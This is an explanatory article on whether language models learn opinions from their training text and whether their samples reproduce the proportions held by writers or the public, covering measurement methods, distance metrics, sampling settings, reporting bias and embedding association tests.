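# Whether language models learn opinions from text, and how well their samples match the people who wrote it

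## What the claim says and how a match is measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Given the words "The mayor is", it might continue with "expected to speak at noon", "a crook", or "doing a decent job". Suppose a researcher collects a thousand continuations, discards those that express no view of the mayor, and finds that 60% of the rest are hostile. The researcher would need different evidence for each of three possible conclusions: that the model picked up hostility toward mayors from its training text, that about 60% of the people who wrote that text dislike their mayors, and that 60% of the public does.

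Researchers have run polls of this kind. *Polling Latent Opinions* (2022) compares the procedure to telephoning a random sample of a population. In *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021), the researchers used prompts such as "Dr. Fauci is" and either took the first nouns or adjectives that followed or ran the output through a tool that scores sentiment. They warned that any single generated tweet may be false, so only patterns across many samples are informative. They also found that "Dr. Fauci is a" can give significantly different results from "Dr. Fauci is", presumably because the extra word requires a noun.

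### How opinions get into a model

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start of training, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this phase pre-training and its product a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as the posts of one online community. To sample text from a model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature setting below 1 sharpens those probabilities before each draw, and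 a setting above 1 flattens them.

The acquisition claim is that a language model learns associations and stances from text. An association is a statistical link between an entity or group and a word, trait or feeling, and a stance is a consistent tendency to support or oppose something. A model learns these because people put their opinions in their writing. To predict letters to the editor well, for example, it has to give angry residents' phrases a high probability in the places where angry residents use them. The proportion claim is stronger. It says that repeated samples from the model show these associations and stances in the same proportions as the population, so if 30% of people favor the mayor, about 30% of the samples do too.

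A model can satisfy the acquisition claim and completely fail the proportion claim. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example. The researchers set a target of 70% for one option and 30% for the other, then called the model 200 times at temperature 1. It returned the 70% option every time. When they swapped the shares, it returned only the other option, so it was picking out the more common answer without reproducing the proportions.

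The same thing happened with real opinion questions. The researchers took 20 items from a US survey collection and paired each with five persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a person with given traits. They ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times, and in 57 combinations the answer never varied. A persona prompt describes a type of person, and people of the same type disagree, so the answers should vary even if a single person would answer the same way every time. Averaging over enough different personas might restore some of the lost variety, but only the variety between types.

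An older paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine models' answers with US survey answers. One of the models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Approval is the dominant view among some groups of Americans, but no large group approves of him at that rate.

### One stance, or many writers' stances

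If a base model calls the mayor a crook, the question of whether it "thinks" so is badly formed. A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows why. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them, without labels showing which type of author wrote each article.

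Of the articles sampled from the trained network, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. The network had therefore distinguished the three types of author and reproduced their equal shares to within three percentage points. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for A articles, which made it produce A statements 89% of the time.

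The network as a whole believes neither A nor B. It represents people who hold those beliefs, and the context determines which of them it imitates. Santurkar and colleagues likewise use "LM opinions" as shorthand for the opinions of the humans involved in making a model. The toy world favors the proportion claim because it has three distinct types of author in equal numbers, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their authors far less cleanly.

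Post-training may change whose opinions a model's samples represent. Marks and colleagues propose that a base model can simulate a vast range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a stance in an assistant's answers may belong to that one character, and taking a thousand samples is like interviewing one respondent a thousand times. A thousand samples from a base model could come closer to a thousand respondents, although identifying those respondents is a separate problem.

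### The training population and the target population

A model's training population is the people whose writing went into it, weighted by how much of each person's writing the developers used. The target population is the people whose opinions a researcher wants to know, such as US adults. Every step between a person having an opinion and their writing appearing in a training set introduces differences between the two populations.

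Most people write little in public. Pew Research Center (2024) found that among US adults on TikTok, the most active quarter made 98% of the public videos, and its earlier work on Twitter found a similar ratio. Websites are skewed too. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to identify who ran them. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Most of the sites that named a location were from the United States or the United Kingdom, and the individuals who ran sites worked most often in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media.

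Developers then filter this text for quality, which removes more text on some topics than on others. One widely used set of rules, which Lucy and colleagues tested, removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about fashion. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training collections.

The weighting can matter just as much. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive supply 76.1% of the tokens in the main training mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The team kept only English pages and deleted exact duplicates, which made up 67% of the web documents at that stage. It then scored the remaining pages by how closely they resembled explanatory answers and chatbot conversations.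 In the team's example of how the scores set the weights, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. No pollster would draw a sample this way, because a column that a hundred newspapers reprinted word for word would shrink to one copy, while a high-scoring explainer could count seven times.

The two populations also gave their opinions at different times. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from September 2019, and they acknowledge that opinions may have changed in between.

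A mismatch with a national survey does not by itself refute the proportion claim, because the model may have faithfully reproduced the opinions of the people who wrote its training text, and those people may not resemble the nation. A match is also ambiguous, since the model's errors in reproducing those opinions can cancel out the differences between the writers and the nation. Only a comparison with the training text can show whether the model reproduced its proportions.

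### Three ways of reading opinions from a model

The most direct measure is the sampled distribution, which comes from asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. The proportion claim is about this distribution. With 100 draws, the measured share of an option whose true share is 50% will typically be off by about five percentage points. Rare answers need far more draws, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which deals with choices among 300 airports, puts the number of calls needed for each distribution in the thousands. If the model replies in free text, the replies also have to be sorted into categories. Grief-Albert and colleagues used another language model for this, and it agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 test cases.

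Researchers can avoid repeated sampling by using the model's token probabilities. In the method Santurkar and colleagues describe, the researcher gives the model a survey question with lettered options and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. If the letters A to D get 0.35, 0.21, 0.105 and 0.035, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens, dividing each by their total of 0.70 gives shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. Taking a very large number of samples at temperature 1, with replies limited to those four letters, would give the same shares. The method fails when an answer is several tokens long, and many commercial services return the probabilities of only the top few tokens. The order of the options can also affect the result.

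The third reading, the stated distribution, comes from a single reply in which the model writes down percentages, such as the share of Republicans who would choose each answer. This reading is a different kind of evidence, because a model that writes "70% and 30%" has described a population without behaving like one. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the description "estimation" and the behavior "emulation".

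These ways of measuring a model's answers often give different results. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three post-trained models to predict groups' answers to the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer ranked most likely in the stated distribution was not the one with the highest token probability. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human answers. According to *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models come closer to human answers when they state a distribution than when researchers build one from sampled answers. An accurate stated distribution therefore supports the acquisition claim, since the model must have learned about the group from somewhere, but it doesn't test the proportion claim.

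### Two distances and two trivial answers

Researchers need a way to measure the gap between the share of people who choose each answer and the share the model gives it. For example, on a question with four ordered answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", people might split 50, 30, 15 and 5%, while the model splits 70, 20, 8 and 2%.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here the differences are 20, 10, 7 and 3 points, which add up to 40, so the distance is 0.20. A fifth of the model's answers would have to change for the shares to match. The measure runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, and it ignores the order of the options.

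Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account by measuring how far along the scale answers have to move for the two distributions to match. It is calculated by comparing running totals. The first option accounts for 50% of people's answers and 70% of the model's, a gap of 0.20. The first two options together account for 80% and 90%, a gap of 0.10, and the first three for 95% and 98%, a gap of 0.03. These gaps add up to 0.33, so the average answer must move a third of a step. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because total variation distance ignores order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" and a model that always picks "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.

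To judge whether a value of 0.33 is good, we need to compare it with the results of methods that use no knowledge of the mix of opinions, such as always giving the most common answer or spreading answers evenly across the options.

| Answers | Shares (%) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Score: 1 − Wasserstein/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 70 / 20 / 8 / 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
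| Always the top answer | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Even spread | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column is Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Wasserstein distance to its largest possible value. Both trivial answers score 0.75, so the model's 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. The trivial answers' scores also vary by question. An even spread scores 0.95 when people split 30, 25, 25 and 20%, and always giving the top answer scores 0.95 when they split 90, 6, 3 and 1%. A researcher who reports only one of these baselines can miss that the other scores well without any knowledge of people's opinions.

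This distorted a real ranking by Liu and colleagues, who scored one Olmo model's stated distributions against 66 countries and regions without instructing the model to imitate any of them. Mongolia came second, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, so a rather flat set of percentages is close to them.

One remedy is to build the baseline into the score. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model improves on the total variation distance of an even spread, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement. By that formula, the model in the table scores 33, and always giving the top answer scores −67. (The benchmark itself divides by an average over each dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people's answers are exactly even.) The best of the 45 models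 tested scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. However, *SimBench* used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained models, so the high scores of post-trained models are weak evidence of what they would produce if sampled.

Whether a model beats its baseline can also depend on the choice of distance. In the free-text experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models did better than an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. The models' samples tended to fall near the right answers on the scale without matching the share of people who gave each answer.

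### Matching the total and missing the groups

Neither distance, applied to a whole population, detects errors that cancel between groups. Suppose a town has two neighborhoods of equal size, and 80% of people in the first approve of the mayor but only 20% in the second. Overall approval is 50%. A model would match that overall figure exactly if it gave 50% for both neighborhoods, which misses the difference between them, or 100% for the first and 0% for the second, which exaggerates it.

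Both errors occur in practice. Grief-Albert and colleagues took six groups of Americans, among them Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and measured how far apart each pair of groups was, in the survey and in the models' sampled answers. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their size in the survey, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. The experiment covered 59 questions about economics and three pairs of fairly small open models. American opinion on economics divides sharply by party, and the base models' ranking has yet to be tested on less partisan subjects.

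## Why predicting text should reproduce its proportions, and when it does not

The argument for the proportion claim starts with the training loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.693 when q is 0.5 and 2.303 when q is 0.1, measured in nats (named after the natural logarithm). Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

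Suppose the words "The mayor is" appear many times in the training text, followed by "great" in 70% of cases and "useless" in 30%. A model that gives "great" a probability of q and "useless" a probability of 1 − q has an expected loss of

−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)).

The average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. The slope of the curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest there. Always choosing the majority word would be best if the score counted correct guesses, but under this score a model with q = 1 has an infinite loss when "useless" appears. An ideal model therefore gives the two words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and its samples split the same way.

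The result holds for any number of continuations. As *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's probabilities and the model's. The entropy comes from the writers' disagreement, and no model can remove it. In this example it is 0.611 nats. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's, and it is zero only when the two match. It is 0.154 nats at q = 0.9 but only 0.006 at q = 0.75, about 1% of the total loss, so training does little to correct an error of five percentage points.

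### From single words to opinions

Most opinions take more than one token to express. The probability of a document is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses, and the same argument applies to whole documents. An ideal model would produce every possible document as often as it occurs, so hostile documents would make up the same share of its output as of the original text, however their authors worded them.

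Real models fall short of that ideal, but in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a weaker condition may be enough to get the shares of different meanings roughly right. They grouped answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and asked whether a model is calibrated, meaning that answers given in 70% of its samples are right 70% of the time. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, taking some probability away from them would lower the loss. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. They also conjectured that training finds these adjustments whenever the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will divide among the meanings.

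The team ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Base models that worked through math problems step by step were poorly calibrated, as the theory implies, because they could not predict their final answers before starting.

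But calibration is an average over many questions, while the proportion claim is about each question separately. Suppose the text splits 90/10 on policing and 50/50 on parking. A model that gives 70/30 on both is calibrated, because the answers it gives 70% of the time have an average share of 70% in the text, yet it is off by 20 points on each question.

### What the argument takes for granted

We can expect a real model's samples to match the text's proportions only if four conditions hold. The model must have enough data and capacity to reach the lowest possible loss. The prompt must resemble contexts in the training text. The samples must come from the model's unaltered probabilities, at temperature 1 and with no tokens removed. The developers must not have trained the model further on another objective.

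A model learns separate proportions for each kind of context, so its output depends on the prompt. Suppose two-thirds of the passages about the mayor come from press releases, where 90% are favorable, and the rest come from a forum, where 30% are favorable. Overall, 70% of the passages are favorable, but an ideal model would continue a prompt that reads like a forum post favorably only 30% of the time. To get 70%, a researcher would have to use two press-release prompts for every forum prompt. Few people wrote about the mayor in the form of a multiple-choice survey question, so we can't use this argument to predict how a model would answer one.

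Sampling settings can spoil the match even if the model is perfect. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring, so probabilities of 0.7 for "great" and 0.3 for "useless" become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84.5% and 15.5%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. If that total is 0.6, "great" reaches it alone and "useless" never appears.

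| Sampling setting | Two answers (%) | Four answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing removed | 70 / 30 | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 74.3 / 25.7 | 55.4 / 29.2 / 12.3 / 3.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5 / 15.5 | 68.5 / 24.7 / 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Nucleus cut-off 0.9 | 70 / 30 | 52.6 / 31.6 / 15.8 / 0 |
| Nucleus cut-off 0.6 | 100 / 0 | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

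These settings act on tokens, and a single opinion may be split across several tokens. If seven different compliments each have a probability of 10% and a single insult has 30%, then 70% of samples are favorable at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 only 44% are favorable, and greedy decoding produces the insult every time. A low temperature can therefore turn a minority opinion into the majority if the people who hold it all use the same word.

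Programmers cut off unlikely tokens because some of them are nonsense. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats this as a trade-off between losing continuations that people do write and allowing ones they never would. Truncation may well be worthwhile for a chatbot, but a researcher who wants to measure proportions loses the rarest opinions first.

Most assistants don't meet the condition about later training. Training on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining, so it mainly changes whose text the model imitates. Training on preferences or rewards instead favors whichever answer scores best. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version also trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version trained on demonstrations were better calibrated.

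The remaining limits are data and capacity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the best possible base model would match its training distribution exactly but would need a prohibitive amount of text. In their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Opinions about obscure subjects are similarly scarce. If only ten people wrote about a small town's mayor, and each had a 70% chance of being favorable, the favorable share in the text would typically differ from 70% by about 14 points. A model may compensate by drawing on what people wrote about other mayors, but its answer then partly reflects opinions of mayors in general.

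### A test with a known target

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check a model's probabilities against the language it learned. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and used its output at temperature 0.85 as the target language. They then trained new networks on a million sentences of this output. Some had the GPT-2 design and one was an LSTM, an older type of network. To test the new networks, they drew 500,000 fresh sentences from the target language and compared each network's probability for each sentence with the true probability.

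The new networks gave most of these sentences too low a probability. This was partly unavoidable, because the error was defined as the logarithm of the network's probability minus the logarithm of the true one. Its average over sentences from the target is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is below zero for any imperfect model. But the formula doesn't determine which sentences are underestimated most. In the experiment, it was the rare ones, by a margin that grew disproportionately with their rarity. Rare sentences tend to be long, which gives small errors more chances to add up, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this would explain.

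Because probabilities add up to 1 and the networks gave rare sentences too little, they must have given other sequences too much. The researchers found no such excess among the most common sentences. They then damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token, which produced 15 million sequences. The networks gave sequences with a few changes about the right probability, but gave those with more changes far too much. Random strings of tokens also received too much, so the networks had moved probability from rare but well-formed sentences to nonsense.

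When the researchers trained networks on 500,000 fresh sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all, the error shrank at first and then leveled off above zero. The same happened when they started from pre-trained GPT-2 models and when they sampled the target language at temperature 1. Another network, trained repeatedly on the same million sentences, matched those sentences' true probabilities almost perfectly after about five passes, but its errors on new sentences remained. Errors were also worse when the target language concentrated its probability on fewer sentences.

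The effect on opinions depends on whether both sides lose the same fraction of their probability to nonsense. If they do, a researcher who discards the nonsense still finds 70/30. If the favorable sentences lose 10% of their probability and the hostile ones lose 40%, the researcher finds 78/22. A minority that writes in unusual ways would lose share, but so would a majority whose members all phrase their view differently. LeBrun and colleagues measured individual sentences and did not sort them by stance, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens. They also acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one.

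### Newer tests

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, came closer to testing a disagreement between two camps. Each math problem in the training text appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution the generating program could have produced and calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability. A network that copies the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

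When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, networks with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger networks, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, came within one percentage point of 50%. When each wrong solution contained a random error instead, the 86-million-parameter networks gave the correct one 59%, and the larger networks gave it about 55 to 57%. The networks reproduced the proportions almost exactly when both kinds of solution were predictable, but gave extra weight to the predictable kind when the other was erratic.

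By analogy, two political camps with settled positions should keep their shares, while a camp with a hundred unrelated complaints might lose some of its share to one with a single slogan. This is speculation, since the experiment dealt with arithmetic and algebra. Consistency also does not fully explain the results, because one false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution still lost some of its share, with the correct solution at 55.6%.

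Krestnikov's smallest networks assigned too much probability to nonsense, the same problem that LeBrun and colleagues found. After training on text with no wrong solutions, a network with 3.5 million parameters still put about a third of the measured probability on wrong ones, but with 86 million parameters this fell to 0.3%. Increasing a network's size can therefore nearly eliminate the problem when the answers are short and follow strict rules.

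Predicting text reproduces its proportions much less well in long passages of ordinary prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters, comparing each model's average uncertainty about the next token in its own writing with its average loss on human writing. The two would be equal in a perfect model. In the tested models, the uncertainty was higher, and the gap widened as the text got longer because each odd token becomes part of the context for later tokens. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already described this amplification and proposed a correction.

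Larger models were hardly better at continuing Wikipedia articles and stories. At roughly the rate of improvement Cao and colleagues estimate for such text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. A temperature below 1 reduced the excess uncertainty but raised the loss on human text, meaning the model covered the variety of human writing less well. One-word answers are therefore safer than long essays when polling a base model, because the model's own mistakes increasingly affect the rest of a long essay.

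### When a few people write most of the posts

Even a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would match the public only if the text did, and some people write far more than others. For example, a town might have 100 residents, 60 of whom approve of the mayor. Ten residents who strongly dislike the mayor write eight critical posts each. Another 20 write one post each, 12 favorable and 8 unfavorable, which matches the town's 60% approval. The other 70 write nothing. Only 12 of the 100 posts are favorable, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would produce favorable posts 12% of the time, even though 60% of the town approves of the mayor.

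Counting each writer once raises the figure to 12 out of 30, or 40%. This is still too low, because 48 of the 70 silent residents approve of the mayor, and reweighting the posts cannot include people who wrote none.

The model is wrong because residents who post often are also more likely to dislike the mayor. If six of the ten prolific residents approved, 60 of the 100 posts would be favorable and the model would be right. Even then, the 100 posts would carry only about as much information as one post each from 15 people. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of an unequally weighted sample by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 10,000 divided by 660.

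In this example, the most active quarter of the town writes 95% of the posts, which is realistic given that Pew Research Center found 98% for TikTok. The size and direction of the error depend on how the prolific posters' opinions differ from everyone else's, which Pew's figure doesn't measure.

### What people leave out

People also choose what to write about, and they tend to skip the obvious. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls the resulting gap between the world and what people write about it "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. The phrase "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

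Gordon and Van Durme attributed the bias to people leaving out what their audience already knows and talking about what they expect to interest others. A resident whose bus comes on time has little to post about, so a forum could be full of complaints in a town where most people are content. The strength of the bias also varies by genre, which means that changing the mix of sources can shift the proportions even if nobody's opinion changes. The counts cover events, outcomes and physical traits, and don't measure the effect on political opinions.

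Reporting bias can distort proportions without reversing their order. Gordon and Van Durme found about 595,000 mentions of brown hair and 383,000 of red. Red hair is much rarer in the population than in those mentions, but brown is still the more common of the two in both. A researcher who only wants to know which opinion is more common may therefore get the right answer from text whose percentages are badly wrong.

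*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models could partly make up for reporting bias, since they were better at judging the plausibility of common things that people rarely mention. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare things, which amplified the bias in their training text. Similarly, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models have trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones because unlikely events get more than their share of the text. Impossible events barely appear, and models correctly give them a low probability.

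Colors make a convenient test because researchers can ask people what color things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected such judgments to test whether models inherit reporting bias about color. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books, and a small model called RoBERTa ranked green first as the color of most bananas. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on 521 objects with much larger models. Counting phrases in the scanned books gave the right color for 36% of the objects, and the small models did about as well. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% after seeing five examples. Its answers also followed human judgments more closely than the phrase counts.

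This is good evidence that large models can learn facts that people seldom state. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the prompt asked for the color that "most" bananas have. A model could correctly answer "yellow" and still write "green banana" more often in a story, which would accurately reflect how people write. The researchers suggest that models may have learned what words like "most" signal.

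Scale has helped less where the missing information is harder to infer. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images to text or describe them. People who caption a photo rarely count the objects, say which one is to the left of another, or mention what is absent. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge web collection really described spatial relations. On tests of counting, position, negation and time order, open models scored 54 points below people on average. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not produce these skills.

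Asking caption writers for the information worked better. Given different instructions, they mentioned number and position two to three times as often for the same pictures, and training on descriptions collected for the purpose improved the models. A survey has the same advantage over a collection of posts, because it includes answers from people who would never have raised the subject themselves.

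### Text from different years

A training set also mixes text from many years. Gordon and Van Durme noted that the web contained a great many statements that George Bush was president, but that their number was no reason to believe them once Barack Obama had taken office. Opinions go out of date too. Suppose posts about the mayor were 70% favorable in the first year and are 30% favorable now. If the training text holds 6,000 posts from the first year and 2,000 recent ones, the mixture is 60% favorable, which doesn't match either year.

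Putting a date in the prompt helps only if the model has learned which opinions go with which dates, and less of the training text is then relevant. The amount people write can also change as their opinions change. Suppose the town writes 500 posts a month about the mayor, 60% of them favorable, until a scandal brings 5,000 posts in one month, 20% of them favorable. Over a year with one such month, 41% of the posts are favorable, although the average of the 12 monthly figures is 57%. An ideal model that cannot tell the months apart would write favorable posts 41% of the time.

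## Comparing models with the text they were trained on

Training a large model twice on different bodies of text is expensive, so researchers who want to know where a model's opinions come from often study existing models and text instead. They measure the same leaning in both and check whether the two measurements are correlated. Researchers first used this method before today's language models existed, on word embeddings, in which a program gives every word a list of a few hundred numbers and adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar numbers.

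### The word embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists treat quicker responses to some pairings as a sign of an association. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues measured the similarity between two words' lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

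The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. An example in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) has "programmer" and "engineer" in X, "nurse" and "teacher" in Y, "he" and "man" in A, and "she" and "woman" in B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine between w and the words in A − mean cosine between w and the words in B.

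The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y.

Suppose the scores are 0.10 for "programmer", 0.14 for "engineer", −0.20 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "teacher". The two means are 0.12 and −0.12, which differ by 0.24. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.154, so d is 0.24/0.154, or 1.56. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large.

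Chance could still explain such a result. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) describes a permutation test to check for this. The researcher divides the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the actual one. Real tests use longer lists, but the four words here can be divided evenly in six ways. The actual split gives the largest difference, so the probability is one in six.

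Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores from the effect size. If every score in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.56. A high d means the embedding separates the two sets of words cleanly, which supports the acquisition claim, but it doesn't measure how lopsided the text was.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings trained on large public collections such as Wikipedia and Google News consistently reproduced the biases that psychologists had found in people. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that Caliskan and colleagues also compared an embedding trained on 840 billion words with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found a correlation of about 0.9 between how much closer an occupation was to female terms than to male ones and the percentage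 of women in that occupation.

This result is striking because the people who wrote the text weren't trying to record employment figures, and their habit of mentioning the unusual could have distorted the order of occupations. But a high correlation only means that the embedding ranks occupations much as the statistics do. To turn an association score into a percentage of women, a researcher would have to fit a conversion to those same statistics. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* points out that the test also mixes views people state openly with ones they might deny holding.

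Garg and colleagues extended the comparison over time in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017). They trained separate embeddings on American text from different periods of the 20th century. Some stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities weakened over the century and others grew stronger. The changes in the embeddings closely tracked US census data on changes in the population and in who did which jobs. This is better evidence than a comparison from a single period, because a constant flaw in the method could not produce the changes.

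### Associations in chatbots

The developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders see a model's internal numbers, and they train assistants not to express stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues therefore put the association test into a prompt in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025). For example, they gave a model a list of words about home and work and asked it to match each word with either a woman's name or a man's. They tested eight post-trained models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found widespread associations that mirrored those in society, even though such models can pass tests that ask about prejudice directly.

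The models most likely acquired the associations from text, and post-training had evidently not removed them. But Bai and colleagues compared the models with known human stereotypes, not with the text itself. Their forced-choice test can also make a slight leaning look unanimous, as greedy decoding does.

### Whether models exaggerate a skew

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites an early case of exaggeration from image recognition. Zhao and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label who was doing what in photographs. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 84% of the photographs the model labeled as cooking.

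Labeling each photograph with the single most likely answer can cause this even when the model's probabilities are right.

A model that does sample can still appear to exaggerate because of the prompt. Suppose a collection of text mentions 1,000 engineers, 800 of them men. Writers call 100 of the women "female engineers" and call everyone else just "engineers". A prompt with the word "engineer" resembles the 900 mentions without "female", and 89% of those refer to men. A model that matched its training text perfectly would continue the prompt with a man 89% of the time, and a researcher who compared this with the overall 80% would wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated.

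In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) found this effect in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator seemed to considerably exaggerate the link between gender and occupation in its training data. However, the training captions often stated a person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. Once they accounted for this difference, most of the exaggeration disappeared.

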